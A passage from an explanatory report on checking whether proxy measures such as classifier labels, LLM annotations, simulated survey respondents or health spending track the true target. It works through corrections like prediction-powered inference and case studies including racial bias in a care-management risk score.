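Here it is about 221, so the 1,000 reviews carry roughly as much information as 221 randomly chosen ones. The estimate now depends heavily on the 200 unflagged accounts. If the experts had found three scams among them instead of two, the estimate would have been 3.2%.

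Reweighting assumes that every kind of case had some chance of review and that, among cases with the same inputs X, the reviewed ones are like the rest. An organisation that set the sampling rates itself knows the right weights. Otherwise it has to estimate them from X, and checking X can't reveal whether reviewers picked cases because of something the database doesn't record.

### Whether the proxy tracks the target case by case

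Now suppose that a classifier has labelled 100,000 cases and experts check 1,000 of them, chosen at random:

| | S: yes | S: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: yes | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| T: no | 60 | 850 | 910 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The two agree on 920 cases, or 92%. That sounds good until one notices that labelling every case "no" would have achieved 91%. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

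kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With these totals, chance alone would produce 80% agreement, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), or about 0.6. This is just below 0.61, the value from which researchers conventionally call agreement "substantial".

Other figures from the same table are less favorable. Bias, the average of S minus T, is 4 percentage points, so the proxy overstates the true rate of 9% by almost half. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it identifies, is 70 out of 90, or 78%. Of the 130 cases it marks "yes", 60 are wrong. A single agreement figure doesn't show which of these problems a proxy has, and how much each problem matters depends on the decision.

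When the proxy is a score instead of a yes-or-no label, analysts also measure calibration error. They sort cases into bands by score, find the gap between the average score and the observed rate of T in each band, and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight. Suppose half the cases score 10% and have a true rate of 20%, while the other half score 40% and have a true rate of 30%. The average score and the overall true rate are both 25%, so there is no bias, but the calibration error is 10 percentage points.

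Analysts can correct bias after the fact by subtracting the average error, and calibration error by fitting a curve that converts each score to the rate observed at that score. Darmon and colleagues prove that a correction that keeps scores in the same order leaves the AUC, which measures ranking, unchanged. If true cases don't tend to score higher than others, the scores lack the information needed to rank them correctly, and the organisation needs a better model or a different proxy.

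A correction can make the overall rate right and still leave the rate for each group wrong. In the two-group example from the opening section, records showed need in 16% of Group 1 and 10% of Group 2, but the true figure was 20% in both. The records understate need by 7 points on average. Adding 7 points to each group's rate gives 23% for Group 1 and 17% for Group 2.

### Correcting a total or an average

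Some decisions depend only on a total, such as how many scam accounts a platform has. Individual errors may cancel or add up in a total. In the example above, suppose the classifier marks 14% of all 100,000 cases "yes". The usual 95% confidence interval is 13.8% to 14.2%. This narrow interval reflects only the uncertainty in the proxy rate and does not account for the gap between S and T.

The relevant check for confidence intervals is coverage, the share of them that contain the true value when someone repeats the whole procedure many times. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Intervals computed from a biased proxy can have coverage close to zero, and more data lowers it further because the intervals narrow around the wrong number.

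Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a correction that starts from an identity:

average of T = average of S + average of (T − S)

The organisation knows S for all N cases, so it can compute the first term directly. It knows T − S only for the n validated cases, but if those are a random sample, their average is an unbiased estimate of the second term. Adding the two gives

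estimate = (average of S over all N cases) + (average of T − S over the n validated cases)

In the example, the estimate is 14% + (9% − 13%) = 10%. This is higher than the experts' own figure of 9% because the proxy rate was 13% among the validated cases and 14% overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few true cases. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator", and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

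The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both terms:

estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of (T − S) ÷ n + variance of S ÷ N )

For yes-or-no labels, the variance of T − S is the share of cases on which T and S disagree, minus the squared bias. Here it is 0.080 − 0.0016 = 0.0784. The margin is 1.7 points, and the interval runs from 8.3% to 11.7%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses this variance in terms of sensitivity and specificity (the share of true negatives that the proxy labels "no").

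That is hardly better than ignoring the proxy. The 1,000 expert judgements alone give 9% with a margin of 1.8 points. If the proxy had been worse, the corrected interval would have been wider than the experts' own. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by letting the data decide how much to rely on the proxy. Written that way, the estimate is

estimate = (average of T in the sample) + λ × (average of S overall − average of S in the sample)

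where λ = 1 gives the original method and λ = 0 ignores the proxy. The value that minimises the variance here is about 0.5. The estimate becomes 9% + 0.5 × (14% − 13%) = 9.5%, with a margin of 1.4 points. Experts working without the proxy would have to review about 1,570 cases to be equally precise.

Both versions need validated cases that represent the population, either through random sampling or through weights that correctly adjust for how the cases were selected. Developers also must not have trained the classifier on these cases or adjusted it after seeing its mistakes on them. Otherwise, S will fit the cases unusually well and the correction will be too small.

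A correction can also do harm. An uncorrected proxy has a squared error that includes its squared bias. The original method removes the bias but adds the noise in its estimate of the bias, which is the variance of T − S divided by n. Darmon and colleagues show that correcting therefore reduces the expected squared error only if

size of the bias > (standard deviation of T − S) ÷ √n

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.28 ÷ √1,000, or 0.9 points, so a bias of 4 points is well worth correcting. With only 40 validated cases, the right-hand side would be 4.4 points, and the correction would add more error than it removed. If the proxy had no bias, correcting it would only add noise.

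The advice to leave a proxy alone when checks find no bias is risky with small samples, because 40 cases will often fail to reveal a bias of 4 points. A safer rule is to skip the correction only if the whole interval around the estimated bias falls within the organisation's written tolerance.

An older correction works from sensitivity and specificity:

true rate = (proxy rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

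The example gives 10.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction of this kind for language models that grade answers. The correction still works if the true rate later changes, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Whether the relation holds in other settings

An organisation often wants to use S where it has no validated cases, such as next month or in a new country. The best evidence is a record of past settings in which it measured both S and the true figure. Analysts can plot the true figure for each setting against the proxy figure and see how closely the points follow a line. They also calculate I², the share of the variation between settings beyond what sampling chance would produce, and commonly treat a value under 25% as low. Teams at Meta relied on this kind of evidence when they accepted a model's early prediction of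 unpaid bills as a guide to the direction of experimental results.

Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, treat the gap between proxy and target as varying randomly between settings. Suppose the proxy figure has exceeded the true one by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between months. If next month's proxy figure is 12%, the method would correct it to 10%, with a margin of error of at least 2.9 points however many cases the proxy covers. The method needs only past totals, so it works even if an organisation has deleted the individual records. Analysts can also apply it on top of prediction-powered inference.

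The method needs data from enough past settings. Darmon and colleagues consider its results unreliable with fewer than five settings, and with fewer than about 30 they recommend resampling the settings to avoid intervals that are too narrow. The method also assumes that the next setting will resemble past ones, which may not be true of a new kind of scam.

### Scam prevalence on a messaging platform

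A case from Meta shows why the order of the checks matters. A team wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Expert review was slow, so the team considered three proxies that could cover more than a million accounts: a larger-scale human review (Proxy A) and two language-model classifiers (Proxies B and C). About 42,000 accounts had an expert's verdict and the proxy labels, but these accounts came from a review queue full of flagged content.

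In that queue, Proxy A agreed strongly with the experts. It also passed the check on standardised mean differences, but the effective sample size was too small to pass because the weights needed to make the queue resemble the platform were extremely uneven. With those weights, the experts' estimate of prevalence fell from 31.9% to 3.0%, and sensitivity dropped sharply, to 17.3% for Proxy A, 31.6% for B and 30.1% for C.

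Reweighting gave more influence to scams that no one had flagged, which the proxies mostly missed, without changing any labels. On the imaginary platform above, suppose a classifier catches 252 of the 280 flagged scams and neither of the two unflagged ones. Its sensitivity in the sample is 89%. After reweighting, the two unflagged scams count for more than a third of all scams, and sensitivity falls to 58%.

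Prediction-powered inference lowered Proxy A's estimate only from 13.9% to 10.7%, still about three and a half times the reweighted expert figure of 3.0%. The method measured the proxy's error in the queue, where it was about 3 points. If the expert figure is right, the error on the platform as a whole was closer to 11 points. An analyst who skipped the representativity check would have reported 10.7% with a confidence interval and no indication of a problem.

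The team rejected all three candidates and began work on combining several proxies. Meta's figures clearly support rejecting Proxy A. At a prevalence of 3.0% and a sensitivity of 17.3%, it correctly flags only 0.5% of all accounts as scams. But it flags 13.9% in total, so about 96% of the accounts it flags would be innocent.

Darmon and colleagues altered the reported figures to protect confidential information, though they say that relative sizes and conclusions are unchanged. They describe the 3.0% as the best available estimate and "not ground truth". That estimate and the three sensitivities come from the same uneven weights that failed the check. The case shows that this queue could not validate these proxies, but it is weaker evidence of how many scams there were.

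A small random sample would have helped more than the large queue. If the true rate is 3%, experts who review 1,000 randomly chosen accounts will find about 30 scams, and their interval will run from roughly 2% to 4%, which rules out 10.7%. Sensitivity would still be poorly estimated with only about 30 scams, so the team would also need to review extra accounts that are more likely to be scams, drawn at known rates.

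Meta employees wrote both the framework and the account of its use, so the evidence comes from people with a stake in the framework. They do report failures in two of six applications, where the checks led teams to reject every candidate.

### Labels from language models

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human reviewers to decide, for example, whether a post is hostile or an answer is helpful. The model's label is a proxy for a human judgement, and researchers usually defend it by citing a high score for agreement with human reviewers on a small sample.

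Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested the conclusions drawn from such labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, collected 13 million labels from 18 models, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. The most common error was missing a real difference, but the models' labels also produced false differences.

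Some tasks with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) above 0.93 still produced wrong conclusions about half the time. Researchers could also change the result by choosing a different model or prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and larger models did better, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes. High accuracy can still mislead, because a conclusion about two groups depends on differential error, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

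Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated models that grade answers and measured how often a test finds a difference between two systems when none exists, which should happen 5% of the time. On rating scales, this false-positive rate was highest when agreement with humans was "almost perfect" (0.80 to 0.90). For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa did reduce the rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

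A likely explanation is that high agreement means little random noise. If a model grades long answers slightly too high, and one system writes longer answers, noisy grades may hide the resulting gap in scores, while consistent grades make it statistically significant. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the results with human labels, however high the agreement.

Adding more models does not replace human labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) cites evidence that different language models often make highly correlated errors. Two models that agree may share a mistake, just as the records and insurance claims both missed people who never saw a doctor. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a correction that needs no human labels, but it must assume that the models' errors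 are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and other recorded information. A user has little way to check this assumption without human labels.

Analyses that rely on human labels can miss real effects. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Methods related to prediction-powered inference reduced false positives to the intended level, but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, about 20% of conclusions were still wrong. After correction, a small sample often shows less than the researcher hoped.

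### Simulated survey respondents

Language models can also stand in for the people who answer surveys, producing surrogate data in place of expensive interviews.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried four ways of generating answers to questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the averages were wrong by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 real answers and the tuned version of prediction-powered inference reduced the errors to between 3% and 5%.

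The corrected estimates relied mostly on the real answers. The tuning gave the simulated answers a weight λ of about 0.05 to 0.3, and they improved precision by at most 14%, equivalent to interviewing 114 people instead of 100. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 people alone. In the diet survey, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven subgroups examined but raised it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

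Those tests used small models that are now old. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including some of the strongest available in late 2026. They measured each one in real people. A model is worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a poll of r randomly chosen people:

r = (variance of one person's answer) ÷ (model's mean squared error)

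On 961 questions from established surveys, each model was worth between 6 and 23 respondents. The range rose to between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, partly because those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better. On surveys covering Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

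These values add to the number of real interviews. A poll of 100 people combined with a model worth 23 interviews is as accurate as a poll of 123 people, which narrows the margin of error by about a tenth. The same model greatly improves a survey of 20 people but makes almost no difference to one of 1,000.

Combining all sixteen models raised their worth only to 25, because they mostly made the same errors. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two simulators is poor evidence that either is right.

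Giving the models real answers to other questions helped far more. When the best model had the real results for half of a survey, its predictions for the remaining questions were worth about 50 respondents, up from 31. For subgroups such as younger voters, giving it the result for the whole population made its predictions worth 163 members of the group, up from 27. The subgroup figures come from one American pollster around one election, so they may not hold for other subjects.

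Worth is an average over many questions, so it is a limited guide to any single one. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Prediction-powered inference has an advantage here because it measures the error on the question at hand. These simulators also can't validate a proxy case by case, because they predict the share of people who give each answer, not the value of T for a particular person.

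### How many human measurements a correction needs

The number depends on how precise the result must be and how closely S follows T. The calculation starts from n*, the number of human measurements that would be enough without a proxy. If S explains a share R² of the variation in T, then even with unlimited proxy data the organisation still needs

n* × (1 − R²)

human measurements. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives an example in which n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. The minimum is 60, and with 2,000 model ratings the study needs 65 human ones. A weaker proxy saves much less. For a target of 100 human ratings and an R² of 0.1, doubling the model ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings required from 95 to 92.

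Arawjo suggests aiming for an R² of at least 0.4, at which each human label is as informative as about one and a half labels without the proxy. Below 0.2, he considers the model not worth using. He recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each condition in a comparison and sets 15 as an absolute minimum. The correction behaves properly with these numbers, but a useful answer usually takes more labels. To estimate a rate of about 10% to within 3 points, an organisation needs about 384 human measurements without a proxy, or at least 192 with a proxy whose R² is 0.5.

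With very small samples, tuning can also make estimates worse than using human labels alone, because the analyst has to estimate λ from the same few cases. *PPI++* shows that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone when samples are large. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact error for small samples. For normally distributed data, the proxy helps only if the correlation between S and T is at least 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.10 with 100 human measurements and 0.25 with 18.

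The organisation should decide in advance how many cases to review. If reviewers keep checking cases until the interval looks good enough, they will too often stop after a lucky run, and an ordinary 95% interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. If stopping early would save a lot of money, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* describes intervals that remain valid whenever the reviewers stop.

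Comparing groups takes the most measurements, because each group needs its own validation sample. With a proxy as noisy as the one in the worked example, estimating the difference in bias between two groups takes about 240 validated cases per group to get within 5 points, and about 1,500 per group to get within 2.

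## Testing whether the error differs between groups: health spending and illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented differential error that routine checks on a commercial model would have missed. The researchers had access, which outsiders rarely get, to the model's inputs, label and scores and to the medical records of the people it scored. Two of them later helped write the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* discussed in earlier sections, and much of its advice comes from this case.

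### The programme, the score and the label

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so places are limited, and health systems use a risk score to decide who gets them. In the system the researchers studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the system sent background information to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply models of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

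The model's inputs (X) came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers left race out. The target (T) was need for care, but the label (S) was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Spending seemed a reasonable label because sick people usually cost more, insurers already record spending, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Predicting spending was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used models, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

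The study covered 49,618 insured primary care patients, 6,079 Black and 43,539 White, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Its data contain 100,009 patient-years, a figure people often quote as the number of patients, as Autor (2025) does in the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*. A patient whom the model scored in three years counts three times in that figure. Three records of one person provide less information than records of three people, so the researchers grouped each patient's records when they calculated confidence intervals.

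### Two tests with opposite results

The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score, once on the label and once on a measure of the target:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

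The spending figures test calibration against the proxy:

E[S | score, Black] = E[S | score, White]

where E means "average". This was very nearly true. Black patients spent about 3% to 4% more than White patients with the same score, so if anything the model slightly underestimated their spending.

The last row applies the same test to the target:

E[T | score, Black] = E[T | score, White]

This was false, because at the score that guaranteed a place, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. At equal scores, their systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier trials and long-term studies link differences of that size to death rates that differ by 7.6% and 30% respectively. Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol.

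Both results can be true because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144. Suppose that each condition adds $2,000 to a White patient's yearly spending, and that a Black patient with the same number of conditions generates $1,801 less. An accurate prediction of $8,000 in spending would then correspond to 4 conditions for a White patient and about 4.9 for a Black patient.

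Black patients cost more than White patients on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. These averages alone would have misled an analyst about the direction of the gap, because spending on Black patients was lower only when compared with spending on equally sick White patients.

An analyst can measure bias here by comparing groups at the same score. The average of S minus T doesn't work because spending is in dollars and illness is a count of conditions.

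Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the disparity, because the label, health spending, tracked illness differently in each group. Adding race would probably have changed little, since the model already predicted spending almost equally well for both groups. Including race can help more when the errors are in the inputs. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk model in a setting where under-reporting of family history differed by race. Black people made up 66.1% of the top half of predicted risk when the model excluded race and 74.4% when it included race.

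The study does not establish why equally sick Black patients cost less. Insured people can still lack transport, time off work or childcare, and these obstacles are more common among poorer patients. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, or Black patients may trust doctors less. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those assigned a Black doctor were more likely to accept recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. An organisation can reject the label without establishing the causes, but it would need to understand them to improve access to care.

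### The chart of need by score and group

In the playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues turn the comparison into a procedure that requires only the model's scores, an external measurement of the target, and each person's group. A hospital can therefore test a model it has bought without knowing how it works.

1. Sort people by score into bands, such as tenths or percentiles, and put the bands on the horizontal axis.
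2. In each band, average the external measurement separately for each group. Plot the averages on the vertical axis, with one line per group and a 95% confidence interval around each point.
3. Test the gap between the groups at the score where the decision changes.

If the lines coincide, people with the same score have the same measured need whatever their group. If one group's line is higher, its members have to be sicker to get the same score. The analyst should also draw the chart with the label on the vertical axis. A gap in this second chart means the model predicts its own label badly for one group, perhaps because the training data included too few of its members, and better data may fix it. In the hospital study, the lines nearly coincided for spending (the label) but separated for illness, which suggests that the error came from the choice of label.

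The test in the last step can use the usual interval for a difference between two averages:

gap ± 1.96 × √( variance in group 1 ÷ n₁ + variance in group 2 ÷ n₂ )

Suppose a smaller health system has 10,000 patients and gives places to the top 3%. Of those 300 people, 240 belong to one group and 60 to the other, and the number of conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups. The margin of error for the difference between the group averages is about 0.7 conditions. A gap of one condition, as in the hospital study, would be clear, but a gap of half a condition could be chance. A system of this size should pool several years of data, allowing for repeated patients, before it concludes that a score is fair.

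Comparing everyone above the cut-off can also mislead if one group has more people far above it. That group's average need will be higher even if people with the same score have the same need in both groups. Comparing people in a narrow band around the cut-off is safer if there is enough data.

An analyst can redraw the chart for each external measurement, as the researchers did. They also checked whether the programme itself had an effect and ruled out a large one. If an organisation has only inferred data on race, errors in the inference carry over to the chart, as a later section explains.

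### From 17.7% to 46.5%

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model.

The researchers took the group above the 97th percentile and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This moved about 29 of every 100 places in the group from White patients to Black patients.

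The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have in the year concerned, which no model could have known in advance. It also only replaced White patients with Black ones, and never gave a place to a sick White patient below the cut-off. The 46.5% figure therefore measures how far the original score departed from equal treatment of equal need, and a hospital should not expect to reach it by changing its label.

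The simulation reveals a problem that an auditor would miss by comparing Black patients' share of illness with their share of automatic places. Based on the study's averages, Black patients had about 18% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, almost exactly their share of automatic places. But the programme is for people with many conditions, and a group can make up a much larger share of those people than of all conditions.

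### Choosing a replacement label

To see what a different label would do in practice, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without race. They used two-thirds of the data for training and tested on the rest. One model predicted total spending. Another predicted avoidable spending, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table gives the share of each outcome that occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

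| Label | Total spending | Avoidable spending | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The largest difference in any of the three outcomes was 4.4 points, while the share of Black patients nearly doubled. A developer who compared the models only on predictive performance could easily have treated the choice of label as a minor detail.

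Avoidable spending is closer than total spending to the programme's goal of saving money. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system interested only in savings would therefore have a reason to switch the label to avoidable spending, and doing so would raise the Black share from 14% to 21%.

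The best replacement depends on the decision. The model trained on chronic conditions captured no more avoidable spending than the original kind of model, so it would be a poor choice for a programme meant to prevent emergencies. It is a better choice for a programme that helps people manage long-term illness. A model could raise the share of Black patients by scoring them too high, so the higher share doesn't prove that a label is better. The evidence has to come from redrawing the chart with the new scores, which the playbook recommends after every change.

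The playbook also suggests training a model to predict high blood sugar among patients whose doctors have tested it. That label would be more objective than spending, but it has the selective labels problem again. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a statistical method for choosing among the same three labels with a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 records. The method could save a lot of work, but someone still has to propose the candidate labels and decide what the programme is for.

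Some buyers can't retrain a vendor's model. The hospital study suggests a partial remedy for them, which is to keep the vendor's score and use a second measure to choose among people whose scores are similar. The researchers simulated this for the 1.3% of patient-years in which patients actually enrolled:

| Way of choosing patients | Black patients | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
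| Actual enrolment, with doctors' judgement | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health, ignoring the original score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Most of the improvement came from using predicted health to choose among patients with similar scores, and very little came from doctors' judgement. The researchers write that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but in their own test the 19.2% under doctors' choices was not significantly different from the 18.3% that random choice would give (p = 0.83). A human reviewer is therefore weak protection against a bad label, at least when the reviewer sees patients the score has already selected.

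If no available variable is close enough to the target, the playbook advises collecting new data or suspending the model.

### The manufacturer's replication

After finishing their work, the researchers contacted the model's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the model's label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess to 7,758 conditions.

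Accounts differ on how large an improvement this was. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, gives 86%. The study gives 84%, and its counts confirm that figure:

(48,772 − 7,758) ÷ 48,772 = 0.84

The replication is strong evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital. The 84% is weaker evidence that the new score tracked need, because chronic conditions were both part of the new label and the measure used to judge it. A model trained partly on a measurement will usually look better by that measurement. This problem arises whenever an organisation retrains a model on the data that exposed its fault. The organisation can avoid it by keeping at least one measurement, such as blood pressure, out of the new label and using it for the final check.

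The study also doesn't show that patients received the improved score. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer only hoped to include the changes in a future version.

### When diagnoses also depend on access

Records of chronic conditions, like the diabetes diagnoses discussed earlier, omit illness that no doctor has diagnosed, so unequal access to care could make them a bad proxy too.

This weakness probably strengthens the evidence for the original finding. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health at equal scores is larger than the recorded one. Suppose the records capture 72% of White patients' conditions and 58% of Black patients'. The recorded averages of 3.8 and 4.8 would then correspond to about 5.3 and 8.3, a gap of 57% instead of 26%. Unequal recording could have created the gap only if the records captured a larger share of Black patients' conditions,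 but the evidence on access suggests the opposite.

Laboratory results could err in the opposite direction from data on chronic conditions, which is a good reason to use both. If doctors order blood tests for Black patients only when they seem very ill, the tested patients will look sicker than Black patients in general.

Missing diagnoses do more harm when a model uses diagnoses as its label, as in the diabetes model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested. The 26.7% share of Black patients under the chronic-conditions label may therefore still be too low.

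In *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, Basu and Berkowitz (2026) assumed the capture rates used in the example, basing them on earlier research. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. Under a 2025 law, states must require some adults on Medicaid to work, train or volunteer from January 2027, but must exempt people who are "medically frail". States look for frail people mainly by searching insurance claims for diagnosis codes, often with tools adapted from models of spending or mortality.

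Basu and Berkowitz simulated the rules of 17 states on 75,043 survey respondents, using self-reported disability as the outside measurement. Existing rules identified 39% of White adults with a disability and 26% of Black adults with one. A redesign with more diagnosis codes, better sharing of records and no need for a doctor's certificate raised the overall share identified from 31.4% to 45.6%, but narrowed the gap between Black and White adults only from 12.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Basu and Berkowitz assumed that claims capture less illness among Black adults, so the simulation can't prove that they do. It illustrates how an organisation could replace spending with diagnoses and find many more people in need, but leave most of a racial gap in place.

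### Need and benefit

The programme's purpose was to help people, and the sickest patients are not always the ones whom it can help most. Obermeyer and colleagues say openly that health systems assume the two are the same. Without that assumption, the target is the difference that the programme would make to someone with inputs X:

benefit = E[outcome | X, no programme] − E[outcome | X, programme]

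where the outcome is something to avoid, such as a hospital stay. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, so benefit is harder to measure than need.

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tested a score that tries to predict how much a patient will benefit from care management. They give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who will cost a great deal but can't use a care manager's help. Someone who has just started insulin may cost less but benefit more from that help. In Washington State, clinics serving 4,694 Medicaid patients switched to ranking by predicted benefit, while clinics serving 4,572 continued to rank by predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. Only about 20% of the patients in the top third of one ranking were also in the top third of the other.

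After the switch, patients in the benefit group had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the roughly 188 expected, a fall of about half. The estimated fall was 65 for Black patients and 106 for White patients, but the intervals overlap widely, so this is little evidence of a racial difference.

The size of the overall effect is hard to accept without a randomised trial. The clinics and the care-management company Waymark decided together which clinics would switch, and all but one of the researchers worked for Waymark. Only 31% of the patients took part in the programme, and they had 208 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months. That would lower the average across all patients by about 64, which is less than the overall reduction of 92. The margins of error are wide enough that the mismatch could be due to chance, but it could also be due to differences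 between the clinics.

The study nevertheless raises a serious doubt about using chronic conditions as a replacement label. Doctors who reviewed the rankings found that ranking by risk favoured people with many long-standing conditions, while ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses, refused prescriptions or recent trouble affording food. A count of chronic conditions could therefore correct a racial bias and still send help to people who gain little from it. Predicted benefit has its own weakness. Both groups included only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted use of emergency and hospital care, so anyone whom that first score missed could not be ranked by benefit.

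### Later tests and current practice

The playbook reports that its authors have since found the same bias in other health systems' models. A test by the actuarial firm Milliman did not find it in two of the firm's own models, which also predict spending. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) compared 135,247 Black people with the same number of White people of similar ages, all with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black people had 21.5 chronic conditions on average and White people had 21.7. With the other model, both groups averaged 22.1.

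This result shows that a spending label does not always produce a visible gap. Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoided one because they do not use past spending and make little use of past procedures, both of which reflect access to care. Their explanation is plausible, and *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* supports it by reanalyzing the hospital data with fewer inputs, as the next section describes.

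But the Milliman test relied on a weaker outside measurement. It counted chronic conditions from insurance claims, which also supplied the models' inputs and the spending they predict. Rode and Leida had no blood tests, and they acknowledge that their analysis misses undiagnosed illness. Across the whole age-matched sample, Black people had 9.4 recorded conditions and White people 9.3. As in the two-group example, equal health could produce those figures, but so could worse health and less complete diagnosis in one group. The test is therefore only modest evidence that the models are fair.

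Seven years after the hospital study, predicting spending or use of care is still standard. Sheth and colleagues write that Medicaid care-management programmes typically use scores for future cost, emergency visits or hospital stays to choose the 3% to 5% of members they target. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes a Medicaid model whose developers checked its cost predictions for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual spending in each group, a test the model in the hospital study would have passed.

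## When the target is never fully recorded: arrests and crime

The researchers who examined the health-spending model could compare its scores with diagnoses and blood tests. Nobody has a comparable record of crime, but courts and police forces still use models to predict it. Reoffending scores estimate the chance that a person will commit another offence, and judges consult them on bail and sentences. Predictive policing systems estimate where crime will occur, to help commanders decide where to send patrols. In both cases the target T is an offence, but developers train the models on police records, often arrests, as the proxy S.

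An analyst who can't measure the target in full can still measure parts of it and work out how incomplete the records would have to be to change a conclusion.

### From offence to arrest

An offence leads to an arrest only if police learn of it, identify a suspect and decide to arrest that person:

P(arrest | offence) = P(police learn of it) × P(they identify a suspect) × P(they arrest the suspect)

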